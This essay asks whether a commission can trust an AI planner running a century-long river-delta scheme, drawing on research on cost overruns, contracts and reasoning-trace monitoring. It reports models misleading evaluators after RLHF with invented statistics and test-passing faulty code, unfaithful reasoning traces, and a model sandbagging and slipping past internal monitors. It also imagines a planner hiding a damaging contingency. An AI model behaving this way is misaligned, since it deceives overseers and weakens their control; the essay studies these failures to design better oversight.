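In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), Bent Flyvbjerg and two colleagues compared the final costs of 258 transport projects with the estimates at the time governments decided to build them. Nearly nine in ten projects cost more than estimated. The average overrun was 28% overall, 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. The estimates had not improved in 70 years. The same researchers later found that new railways carried, on average, only about half as many passengers as forecast.

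Flyvbjerg and his colleagues argued that honest errors should include both overestimates and underestimates, and should shrink with experience. They suspected that promoters had deliberately understated costs to win approval. But choosing between plans can produce a similar pattern of underestimates without any dishonesty. If a government compares ten honest estimates and builds the project with the lowest one, that estimate will often be too low.

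A planner that searches through many plans could make this problem much worse. Suppose every delta scheme is really worth 50 points, and the planner's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest estimate among ten schemes will average about 65, and the highest among a million will average about 99. The chosen scheme will still be worth only 50, so the commissioner will be disappointed even if the planner reports its estimate honestly.

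Flyvbjerg's remedy is reference-class forecasting, which builds on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The forecaster finds a group of similar finished projects, compares their results with their estimates, and adjusts the new estimate by the typical difference. British guidance from 2004, based on Flyvbjerg's data, recommended adding 23% to the estimate for a bridge or tunnel to have an even chance of staying within budget, and 55% to have an 80% chance. If sea barriers follow the same pattern, a commissioner with an estimate of 10 billion would need to set aside 15.5 billion for an 80% chance of staying within budget.

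Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) tested the method on data from real projects and found that it predicted cost and duration better than the usual techniques. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016), Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock reported that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores in forecasting tournaments by 6% to 11%. The training taught people to use comparison classes, but it also covered other techniques, so comparison classes may account for only part of the improvement.

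Planners can correct the budget for a flood barrier by looking at what other large structures actually cost, because people have built many of them. But there is no similar set of past projects to compare with a century-long plan for a river delta.

### Winning approval without deserving it

If Flyvbjerg was right, the promoters made their plans look better than they were because approval brought them money. Training can give an AI agent a similar tendency. Developers often have people rate a language model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and train the language model to produce answers the second model scores highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training made answers more correct or only more convincing.

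Researchers trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They had too few human ratings of programs, so they rewarded code for passing the two simplest tests, which resembled the checks people tended to run. Then 35 people had three minutes to judge the answer to each question, and ten programmers had ten minutes to judge each program.

People approved more of the models' work after the models were trained, but the work was hardly more likely to be right. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the question task and from 47% to 70% in another. For programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. The trained models supported wrong answers with invented statistics and selective quotations. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

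The evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' work as before, so reduced effort does not explain why they were misled. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less often. The models were very small by 2026 standards, and people with more time might have caught more errors. But developers of an AI that makes century-long plans could not easily reward correctness, because the results would come too late for training.

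A planner could also argue for its plan directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in typed conversations, in four experiments with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics and prepared for about eight hours. They moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something unrelated. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points more.

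The effect extended to charitable donations. When people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to a professional fundraiser.

Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could supply. It answered almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

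People could hardly tell whether the claims were true. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the other side had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

Five to ten months later, the AI's influence on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the human persuaders' influence was no longer detectable.

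These results suggest that the commissioner could limit how much the planner may write and how quickly it may reply, and could wait several months before signing. Nobody has tested either precaution on officials who have to approve a plan, and a short submission might leave out details that her engineers or a rival debater need to find a flaw. The people in the experiments had no engineers to consult and no duty to check anything, and the researchers had told the AI to persuade them. A commission should be harder to sway, although nobody has measured by how much.

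### How overseers lose their judgement

A commission that works with a planner for decades may gradually become worse at judging the planner's plans. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of AI agents weakens the abilities people need to oversee them. It is a position paper that draws on other people's studies and reports no new experiment.

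In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more work automation does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they most need to take over. According to Mitchell and colleagues, users who have to approve one action after another also stop reading closely. If developers then treat those approvals as signs of success, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which encourage still less scrutiny.

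Researchers have found evidence for parts of this cycle, but nobody has demonstrated all of it. Some of the evidence is users' own reports, and some is early research, such as a study of brain activity in people writing essays. One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people pages to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorize actions in a plan already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents are changing.

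The delta's main reviews are ten years apart, so fatigue from constant approvals may matter less there than loss of skill. By year 60, the commission may have no engineer who has ever set the recharge rates without the planner. Its staff could keep the skill by regularly doing some of the work unaided, one of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues suggest. They also recommend that reviewers write down their own view before seeing the agent's, and that nobody who benefits from a plan's approval should review it.

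Another suggestion is to plant known errors in an agent's work and see whether reviewers catch them. Suppose the commission hides ten errors in a copy of the plan, and the engineers find seven of them along with 14 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the plan probably contained about 20 real errors, of which about six remain. The test can't estimate how many harder-to-find flaws there are, and it can't cover contingencies that nobody has thought of. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may learn to score well without reviewing any better.

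### What users want to know during a long task

In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals who already delegate long tasks to AI to write instructions for a long project, once for a human colleague and once for an AI. The professionals gave the colleague a goal and room to explore, but gave the AI detailed rules because they expected it to take instructions literally and press on when it should stop and ask.

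In a study by Petridis and colleagues, participants wanted the AI to question unclear goals before starting. One participant also wanted a daily report on what the AI had learned, where it was stuck, what it would do next and whether its thinking had changed. The researchers propose that an AI show a rough draft of the result early, do a quick trial run of the whole job, and check in when it reaches a milestone or an ambiguity. Participants only wrote instructions and didn't run the projects, so the study shows what they wanted but not whether getting it would have improved their decisions.

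A rough draft of the delta plan is easy to provide, but a trial run of the whole century is possible only in a simulation. Asking the planner how its thinking has changed could be especially useful to a commissioner who arrives in year 40. If the planner answers honestly, she would learn which of the reasons her predecessors accepted no longer hold.

None of these studies followed a plan for decades to see whether the people who approved it had been right. The research projects took three months, and even Flyvbjerg's record covers construction costs and early passenger numbers, not whether a railway still served its purpose 50 years later.

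## Does a promise of contingency planning justify trust?

When the commissioner raises a danger that she can't judge for herself, the planner may answer, "I have planned for what may go wrong." The planner is then claiming that its list of possible problems is complete, that its response to each would work, and that it will carry out those responses when needed.

Each claim needs its own evidence. Engineers can test a planned response by rehearsing it or by finding out how well similar responses worked elsewhere. To believe that the planner will act as promised in year 60, the commissioner needs to know what would make it do so, or what would happen if it didn't. The hardest claim to establish is that the list of contingencies is complete, because the evidence would have to concern events that are not on the list.

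### What a good list leaves out

Suppose that a serious shock hits the delta once every five years on average, and that one shock does not make another more likely. It could be a record storm, a fuel shortage or a quarrel with the upstream province. About 20 shocks will then arrive in a century. If the plan covers a share c of them, the chance that at least one uncovered shock arrives is

1 − e^(−20(1 − c))

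A plan that covers 90% of shocks leaves an 86% chance of at least one uncovered shock in the century. Covering 99% leaves an 18% chance, and reducing the chance to 5% requires covering about 99.7%.

A ten-year term is again too short to reveal the difference. Even if the list covers only 90% of shocks, a commissioner has an 82% chance of never facing an unlisted one. Confirming 99% coverage would take about 300 listed shocks in a row, or 1,500 years, just as showing that an agent rarely fails takes 300 flawless runs.

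These figures assume that covered shocks do no harm. The table adds the other two claims, that each response works and that the planner carries it out, and assumes the same probabilities every time.

| Shocks on the list | Responses that would work | Responses carried out | Chance that at least one shock gets through in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| 99% | 100% | 100% | 18% |
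| 99% | 99% | 99% | 45% |
| 99% | 95% | 99% | 75% |

Responses to different contingencies can interfere with each other. For example, a plan might send the same 40 mobile pumps to the eastern district after a storm and to the western district after a power failure, even though a storm can cause a power failure. A list of 50 contingencies contains 1,225 pairs, so engineers who have tested each response only on its own have tested very little of what could happen.

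The planner can also complete its list of contingencies just by adding a catch-all entry, such as "the planner will respond appropriately to any other emergency". This covers every possible shock but gives engineers nothing to test. The commissioner should count an emergency as covered only if the list names a response to it that someone could rehearse.

### Why the planner can't confirm its own list

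Economists have studied this problem because contracts, like plans, leave out many things that later happen. *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) distinguishes an event someone has never thought of from one they have considered and given zero probability. Telling someone that an event "might or might not happen" gives them no information about how likely it is, so they have no reason to change their plans if they had already ruled it out, but it may change what they do if they had never thought of it.

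Suppose an engineer tells the planner that a foreign mussel might or might not settle in the recharge pipes, without saying how likely this is. If the planner then adds pipe inspections to the scheme, the mussel was missing from its list of contingencies.

Asking the planner what else is missing may not help, because it may be unaware of what it has failed to consider. Standard models of knowledge assume that people who don't know something are aware that they don't know it. This is true of a basketball fan who can't remember how Vancouver did against Sacramento last season. But if he has never imagined that the league might set up a team in Toulouse, he isn't aware that he doesn't know whether it will.

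Dekel and colleagues proved that the standard models leave no room for the Toulouse case. Let Ω be all the states of the world in the model, K(E) the states in which the planner knows that E is true, and U(E) the states in which it is unaware of E. They assume that a planner unaware of E does not know E and does not know that it doesn't know it. It is also unaware of its own unawareness, and it never knows that E in particular is what it has missed. The last assumption makes K(U(E)) empty, so "not K(U(E))" is the whole of Ω. It follows that

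U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ not K(not K(U(E))) = not K(Ω)

In the standard models, the planner always knows that the true state is in Ω, so "not K(Ω)" is empty. U(E) is therefore empty too, which means the planner is never unaware of anything. If a planner calculates its risks with such a model, the probabilities will add up to 100% no matter what the model omits.

A planner can still know in general that its list has gaps. Dekel and colleagues also use "unforeseen" for things that people could have thought of with more time, so a very capable planner might foresee far more than a human team. They note that relevant events are easier to anticipate in the near future than in the distant future, which is one advantage of short contracts. The planner's list may therefore be much better for the first ten years than for the last ten.

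The commissioner could estimate the coverage of the planner's list by asking hydrologists, harbour pilots and historians to write down 30 shocks without seeing it, then checking how many are on it. If 27 are, the estimated coverage is 90%, though with so few shocks the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 98%. The estimate will be too high if the outsiders have the same blind spots as the planner, which copies of the planner would be especially likely to have.

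### Do readers notice missing branches?

The commissioner might hope to spot a serious gap when she reads the list. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether people can do this. A fault tree is a diagram that starts with a failure and branches into its possible causes. The tree in the study started with a car that fails to start, and its main branches included the ignition, the fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems".

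One group saw the full tree, with seven main branches, and estimated how many of 100 imagined cases of a car failing to start belonged to each branch. Another group did the same with a tree from which the researchers had removed three main branches. Removing branches doesn't change why cars fail to start, so the second group should have assigned all the cases from those branches to "all other problems". For example, if people with the full tree gave 40 cases to the three branches and 8 to "all other problems", people with the short tree should have given 48 to "all other problems".

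They moved far too few. Both students and experienced mechanics were insensitive to the missing branches. In a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but they still did not adjust fully. The commissioner's engineers should therefore read the list more critically than she can, but she shouldn't expect them to notice everything that is missing.

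Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, examined three possible reasons for the error. People may not think of causes that the tree doesn't show (availability). They may be unsure where a branch ends, and count a faulty starter motor under "battery" (ambiguity). They may also assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility). Ambiguity would make the original result less worrying, because people would have remembered the missing causes but counted them under other branches. If credibility were the reason, the result would be more worrying for the delta, because people would be least likely to question omissions by a planner with an excellent record.

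Omissions may also be deliberate. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) reviews research on why contracts have gaps, and one reason is that someone who knows about a missing contingency may keep quiet because mentioning it would reveal information that makes the deal less attractive. A planner that learned in training to win approval could have the same reason to leave out the salt that its recharge will bring into the wells in year 45. Its list might cover 99% of shocks and still omit the one that would have led the commissioner to reject the plan.

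### What happened to the nuclear industry's lists

Nuclear engineers have made some of the most thorough lists of possible failures. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study used fault trees to work out how accidents might begin and spread. It estimated that a reactor core would melt about once every 20,000 years of operation.

In 1979 part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, after a valve stuck open and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. At the study's rate, the expected number of core melts in that time was less than one, but at least five cores had melted completely or partly, three of them at Fukushima in Japan.

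The comparison is rough because the study examined two American plants, and the Soviet reactor at Chernobyl had a very different design. The three meltdowns at Fukushima were also not independent, because one tsunami flooded the emergency generators of several reactors at once. A planner that lists the failure of each backup separately may overlook such a shared cause and conclude that losing all of them is almost impossible.

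The tsunami was a contingency that the plant's operator had foreseen. The plant's defences assumed waves of about 6 metres, but in 2008 the operator's own analysts calculated that waves of more than 15 metres were possible. Managers asked for further study instead of building higher defences, and nobody had carried out a response by the time waves of about 14 metres hit the plant.

Listing possible failures was still worthwhile. The 1975 study had drawn attention to small leaks and operator mistakes, both of which mattered in the Three Mile Island accident. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the nuclear industry began using this kind of risk assessment after that accident, and NASA recognised its importance only after losing the space shuttle Challenger. Such lists help engineers find weak points, but their record gives little reason to believe a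 claim that a list is complete.

### Promising a result instead of a list

The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart accepted that contracts always leave things out and asked who has the right to decide about them. On their account, ownership gives someone this right, so whoever owns the pumps decides what to do with them in situations the contract doesn't cover. For the delta, the question is whether the commission or the planner decides what to do when something happens that is not on the list.

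Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, gave the main argument that gaps in the list of contingencies need not matter. People care about events only because of how those events affect them. If they can forecast the possible effects and their probabilities, they can write a contract about those effects and fill in the physical details once they know what has happened.

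In their scheme, one party might announce after the event which actions are possible and what each is worth to both sides. The other party can challenge the announcement. Because the rules punish both false announcements and false challenges, honesty is each party's best choice. In the delta, the planner could promise that after any shock it will choose the repair that saves the most farmland for the money. Rival engineers could then challenge it by proposing a better repair, and nobody would need to have foreseen the mussel.

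In an everyday example from Dekel and colleagues, a commuter doesn't need a list of all the roadworks and ambulances that might delay her if she has a good estimate of how long each route takes. Similarly, a commissioner with records of 500 finished delta schemes could ignore the planner's list of contingencies and look at how many had failed.

But she has no such records, and Maskin and Tirole assume that both parties can forecast the effects, while the delta's planner might see only 50 years ahead. They also assume that both parties learn what has happened, although they suspect that their result would hold without this assumption. Finally, the parties must either be able to commit not to renegotiate or be at least slightly averse to risk. Maskin and Tirole were criticising economic models that assume highly rational people, and they acknowledge that the cost of foreseeing and describing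 events matters in real life.

Economists took the criticism seriously. *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) responded with a model meant to give the theory a rigorous basis. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *An Intellectual Contract Honored* quotes the finance professor Luigi Zingales as writing that Hart, at 60, "had the intellectual courage to admit defeat" over his original foundations.

A promise can also fall short when people understand an event but can't describe it fully. *Unforeseen contingencies* (Al-Najjar, Anderlini and Felli, 2002) studies events whose probabilities and consequences everyone knows, but for which every written description omits something important. Suppose the planner promises to act if the yearly average salt level in the wells passes a limit. Two salty weeks in the planting season could ruin a crop without pushing the average over the limit. Everyone would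 recognise this as the harm the promise was meant to address, but the wording doesn't cover it.

### Filling the gaps with common sense

Human contracts work despite their gaps because people fill them in. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the example of a worker paid for each box she carries across a room. If a vase later appears in her path, she walks around it, though her contract doesn't cover vases. She knows that a court or her employer would hold her responsible for breaking it, and that she would blame herself. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over.

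Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that flaws in an AI's reward are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", for many of the same reasons that contracts have gaps. Designers can't think of everything or turn everything they care about into a reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suspect that a robust solution will need an AI that can consult norms outside its reward, as the worker does. They don't think designers can write all those norms into the AI, because it may be right to break the vase if the boxes contain urgent medical supplies.

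Developers have made progress on this since 2018. Language models learn from a huge amount of human writing, and most would now say a robot should avoid the vase. But a model that can state a norm may still not follow it. The OpenAI model that published its results on a public website had two conflicting instructions and followed the one its overseers would have rejected.

The delta plan will also have gaps that no norm covers. If the sea rises faster than any branch of the plan allows for, the planner may have to choose between saving a large town and saving five villages that were promised protection in writing in year 3. People in the delta would disagree about which choice was right, so the planner couldn't find the answer by asking what any reasonable person would do.

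### Cheap talk and real commitments

Even a complete list of good responses is useless if nobody carries them out. Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can enforce it. Cheap talk can still be informative when both sides want the same thing. For example, a passenger has no reason to lie to a taxi driver about where she is going. But the commissioner doesn't know whether the planner shares her aims, and a planner with bad aims can make the same promise as easily as one with good aims.

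A promise is better evidence of reliability if it is harder for an unreliable planner to make than for a reliable one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe the economist Michael Spence's model of education, in which employers offer high wages to applicants with a certain level of schooling. If schooling is much harder for less able people, only the able will find it worth getting, and employers can identify them by their degrees even if they learned nothing useful.

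They suggest that an AI's willingness to ask for human input could work in the same way, because an AI that wants what people want loses less when they overrule it than a misaligned AI does. But the commissioner would have to look at what the AI asks about as well as how often it asks. A planner could consult her 500 times a year about paint and pump schedules, where it expects her to agree, and never ask about the decisions on which they differ.

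Penalties are harder to apply to an AI than to a person. Nobody can fine a planner that owns nothing, and a threat to shut it down works only if it acts to avoid being shut down. Its developer could put up a bond that the government keeps if the planner breaks its promise. That would give the developer a reason to build and maintain the planner well, but the developer might not exist in year 60. Distant penalties are also weak, because at the earlier discount of 3% a year, a penalty in year 60 counts about 16% as much as the same penalty today.

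Reputation might work better if thousands of other governments use the same planner and would stop using it if it broke a promise. But they would have to find out about the broken promise, and the planner or its developer would have to care about losing them.

The most dependable commitments take the choice away from the planner. For example, the commission can hold the key to the reserve fund or install a mechanical limit that no software can override. An AI can be part of such a commitment, but the commission is then relying on these controls and the people who guard them, and the planner's promise adds very little.

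Locks also cause trouble when something unexpected happens. Suppose a floodgate closes automatically whenever the sea passes a certain mark. If the river floods during the same storm, the closed gate will trap the water in the delta. A person at the gate would open it as soon as the tide fell below the river, but a lock designed without this case in mind might keep it shut. The more firmly the commission binds the planner to its listed responses, the less the planner can do about anything missing from the list.

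An AI planner's promise can be tested in a way that a human's can't. Before signing, the commission could keep an exact copy of the planner and run it through 1,000 simulated emergencies. If the copy often ignores the promised response, the commissioner knows that the promise is unreliable. If the copy responds as promised, that is weaker evidence that the promise is reliable, because the planner might recognise the simulation, and because the system running the delta in year 60 will probably be a different one.

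### The case for general preparations

The strongest argument for trusting a promise of contingency planning is that it includes general preparations, which can help with problems the planner didn't foresee. Spare pumps, trained crews, money in reserve and regular surveys would help with a blocked pipe whatever the cause, even if the planner never considered that mussels might block it.

General preparations can protect a plan as well as a much longer list of contingencies. If the list covers 90% of shocks and general preparations can handle nine in ten of the rest, only 1% of shocks get through. The chance that at least one gets through over a century is then 18%, the same as for a list that covers 99% of shocks. If the preparations can handle only half of the unlisted shocks, the chance is 63%.

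The economist David Kreps showed how a preference for keeping options open can reveal that someone expects surprises. In a simple version of his model, the value of having a set of options m is

V(m) = Σ_θ max_{b ∈ m} U(b, θ)

Here θ is a situation that the planner will learn about only later, b is one of the options, and U(b, θ) is how useful b would be in θ. The formula takes the best option in each situation and adds up the results. An extra option can't lower the total, and it raises the total only if it would be the best choice in some situation.

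The commissioner can apply this idea to the scheme's budget. If the planner has assigned all the money and land to listed contingencies, it is acting as if its list is complete, even if it says that nobody can foresee everything. If it has kept 15% of the budget free for no stated purpose, it is acting as if its list has gaps. She can't tell from the budget how many surprises it expects, because, as Dekel and colleagues point out, very different sets of imagined situations can lead to the same choices.

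A preference for flexibility is not necessarily a sign of honesty, because a planner that wants more power would also like a large fund with no stated purpose. A proposal for such a fund is more reassuring if the commission controls the money and the planner has to ask for it.

General preparations are easier to check than whether a list of contingencies is complete. An inspector can count spare pumps, measure how many weeks of fuel are in the tanks and time how long the planner takes to produce a new schedule after losing a pumping station. But someone has to repeat the inspection, because a finance minister looking for savings may cut reserves that have sat unused for 30 years.

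Reserves also have to survive the shock. If all the spare pumps are in one warehouse on low ground, a single flood could ruin them, just as the tsunami ruined the generators at Fukushima. Some steps, such as resettlement, can't be undone even with reserves.

### Turning the promise into something to check

The policy analyst James Dewar and his colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method that starts with a plan's assumptions instead of a list of disasters. *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) explains that organisations can often trace unwelcome surprises to an assumption their leaders had forgotten they were making. Dewar writes in the book that the need to face uncertainty honestly drives the method, not how likely a plan is to succeed.

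The method has five steps. Planners first identify the plan's assumptions, then pick out those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. *Assumption-Based Planning*, from the newsletter The Lateral Lens, defines an assumption as load-bearing if the plan would have to change significantly were it false. An assumption is vulnerable if some plausible event could make it false. For each assumption that is both, planners choose signposts, or warning signs to watch for. They then plan shaping actions to keep the assumption true and hedging actions to prepare for its failure.

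One assumption in the delta plan is that the river will carry at least 400 cubic metres of water per second in the dry season. This assumption is load-bearing because the recharge can't work without the water, and vulnerable because the upstream province could build a dam. A falling dry-season flow at the border would be a signpost. A treaty that pays the province to release water would be a shaping action, and buying land for a reservoir would be a hedge.

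This partly gets around the problem of unforeseen contingencies. The flow gauge will show a low reading whether the cause is a dam, a drought, a war or something nobody imagined. The commission only has to notice that the assumption has failed, and can find out the reason later. The method still misses assumptions nobody has stated, and RAND claims only that the method helps planners find as many assumptions as possible.

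Dewar also links signposts to warning times. Suppose a replacement pipeline would take 12 years to build, and a dam would start holding back water seven years after the province issued a permit. If the commission waits for the permit, the delta will go without enough water for five years. The commission needs an earlier signpost, such as the province's first survey of the dam site.

A signpost is useful only if it leads to action. The plan should specify a threshold, who measures it and the response, for example: "If the commission's own gauge shows less than 400 cubic metres per second in two dry seasons out of five, work on the reservoir starts within six months." The commission has to own the gauge because a planner that measures its own triggers can avoid setting them off. The commission also has to expect false alarms. If the plan has 20 triggers and each has a 2% chance of going off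 by mistake in any year, about a third of years will have at least one false alarm. After several of these, officials may want to relax the thresholds, so the plan should require them to publish their reasons first.

Crews should also rehearse the responses, preferably without warning and with a problem the instructions don't cover. If, according to the plan, they can install 40 mobile pumps within 12 hours, the commission can pick a night and time them. The rehearsal would show whether the pumps work and the crews know what to do, but not whether the planner would give the order in a real emergency.

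The plan also needs a rule for handing decisions back to the commission. When an event fits none of the branches, or a key assumption fails, the planner should stop any work that can't be undone, keep the pumps at the last approved rates and ask the commission what to do. Someone besides the planner must also judge whether an event fits a branch, since the planner could stretch a branch about "unusual rainfall" to cover almost anything. A storm surge may leave only a few hours to respond, so the planner will need some emergency powers. Those powers should expire after a few days unless the commission renews them.

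Such a rule helps only if the commission is able to make the decision. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the ability to decide in practice. If a commissioner gets the decision back but no engineer has ever set the recharge rates without the planner, she has only formal authority and will probably ask the planner what to do.

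## Is the plan that is shown the plan being followed?

A commissioner who takes office in year 40 will find the approved plan on her shelf, but the planner may not be following it. The planner chooses each pumping rate through a vast number of calculations inside a neural network, and nothing forces those calculations to match the document. It may have written one plan for approval while pursuing another, or it may have started with the approved plan and gradually moved away from it without intending to deceive anyone.

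### How rewritten notes change a plan

A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once. During long tasks, the harness often saves notes and gives the model a summary of its earlier work. After a few rounds, the model is working from a summary of earlier summaries.

In the delta, the approved plan might contain the rule "pump no more than 50 cubic metres an hour beside the old town until engineers have inspected its foundations". The planner might shorten this in its notes to "old town: limit of 50 until inspection", and later to "old town: temporary limit of 50". Years afterwards, the planner might read that the limit was temporary and lift it, though nobody had inspected the foundations.

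If the plan has 200 such conditions and each one has a 99% chance of surviving each yearly rewrite, about 121 will remain after 50 years. Nobody knows the real rate over decades, since the forgetting that OpenAI reported in July 2026 happened within weeks.

The commission can slow this drift by making the planner work from the original document at every review. To test whether the planner uses the document, engineers could give a copy of the planner a version of the document that halves the recharge in one district. If the copy lowers its pumping rates for that district, the document affects at least that decision; if it doesn't, something else is guiding the copy.

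### Why hard tasks leave a written trail

The commissioner can also read the planner's reasoning trace. The main case for doing so is in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations.

The argument depends on how transformers work, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models. Information passes up through a fixed stack of layers before the model writes each word. It can return to the lower layers only through the words the model has already written, which the model reads again. In a network with 100 layers, a chain of calculation can therefore be only about 100 steps long before the next word appears, but over 1,000 words of reasoning it can be up to about 100,000 steps long.

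A model that needs a long chain of calculation must write some of it out in its reasoning trace. Working out a century of pumping rates would almost certainly be hard enough to require this. Because models learn from human writing, by default they write their reasoning in language that people can follow.

Models also write out reasoning they could do internally. This habit has helped researchers catch misbehaviour, because models that exploited a flaw in a test often wrote in the trace that they were going to. Different training can remove the habit, but models will still need to write during hard tasks as long as the network has the same structure.

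The dishonest part of a plan may take so little reasoning that a model doesn't need to write it down. Calculating how water will move through the delta takes pages of work, but deciding to pump beside the monitoring wells takes a single thought. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a trace could contain only harmless-looking reasoning while the incriminating reasoning stays inside the network. They also consider it an open question whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning.

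### When the trace is a justification

A trace can also describe reasoning that never took place. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic. When the model added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated that the answer was near 92 while another worked out that it ended in 5. When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

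In another test, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by five, and the user said he had got 4. The model couldn't calculate the cosine, so it divided the user's answer by five and wrote 0.8 as if it had calculated the cosine. The researchers confirmed this by suppressing the parts of the network that represented the user's 4 and the division by five, which made the model less likely to write 0.8. They also changed the user's answer, and the model's reasoning changed to reach the new one. When the problem instead required the square root of 0.64, which the model could calculate, it reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

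A planner that knows the commissioner prefers barriers could work backwards in the same way, choosing a rate of sea-level rise that justifies them. Her engineers would see an orderly calculation. She could test for this by telling one copy of the planner that she prefers barriers and another that she prefers resettlement. If the two copies assume different rates of sea-level rise, at least one of them is fitting its assumptions to her wishes.

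Researchers have seen this behaviour outside arithmetic. *What's the plan?* (2026) cites studies in which people nudged models towards wrong answers, and the models, including newer ones trained to reason at length, frequently wrote reasoning to support those answers. Korbak and colleagues point out that such studies typically use simple questions, which a model may be able to answer without the trace. The commissioner therefore can't use their results to estimate how much would be missing from the trace of a hard calculation.

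*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring whether a reasoning trace is readable (legibility) and whether it includes the reasoning behind the answer (coverage). These measures could reveal that traces are turning into gibberish or leaving out steps. They would be less useful for detecting a convincing false justification, which may be clear and seem complete.

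### The fall in readability with GPT-6 Astra

In 2025, Korbak and colleagues warned that the chance to read traces might not last. Heavier training on results alone could let traces drift from ordinary language, and training that rewards traces for looking good could make them less honest. New network designs might do long calculations without producing a written trace. Korbak and colleagues urged developers to measure how well people could monitor each model's traces, publish the results, and consider going back to an earlier version of a model if monitoring became harder.

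In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitorability had declined in its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what appeared in its trace, and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's technical documentation as calling the decrease "substantial".

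OpenAI stressed that these findings came largely from tests in which people had told the model to evade monitoring. It had seen no evidence that Astra hid reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, so the danger might be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. If so, reviewers of the delta plan could read how the AI calculated pumping rates, but not necessarily its decision to favour the monitoring wells.

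The company also judged Astra to be better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for its coding agent, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. But if the monitor relied partly on traces, the drop in flags is hard to interpret. A monitor would raise 40 flags if it caught 80% of 50 cases of misbehaviour, or 40% of 100 cases.

One possible cause is a change in the network. The trade outlet Forkast reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a technique that can pass information through the same layers several times before the model writes a word. This would weaken the argument that hard reasoning has to appear in the trace. Forkast also reports that a measure of the model's control over its trace rose from 16.1% to 60.9%. OpenAI's overview doesn't mention the technique or the figures, but it calls for ways of auditing models that don't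 depend on the trace.

### Reading plans inside the network

Researchers can instead look for the plan in the network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. The network might not use a pattern that matches the plan, so researchers change the pattern and see whether the behaviour changes too.

The clearest example comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of its rules. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the network's activations for each square whether the agent would later step onto it, and from which direction. Other probes predicted where the agent would push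 the boxes.

Together, the predictions formed routes across the board. Some routes changed before the agent moved, apparently because it had found a problem with them. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five turns before starting.

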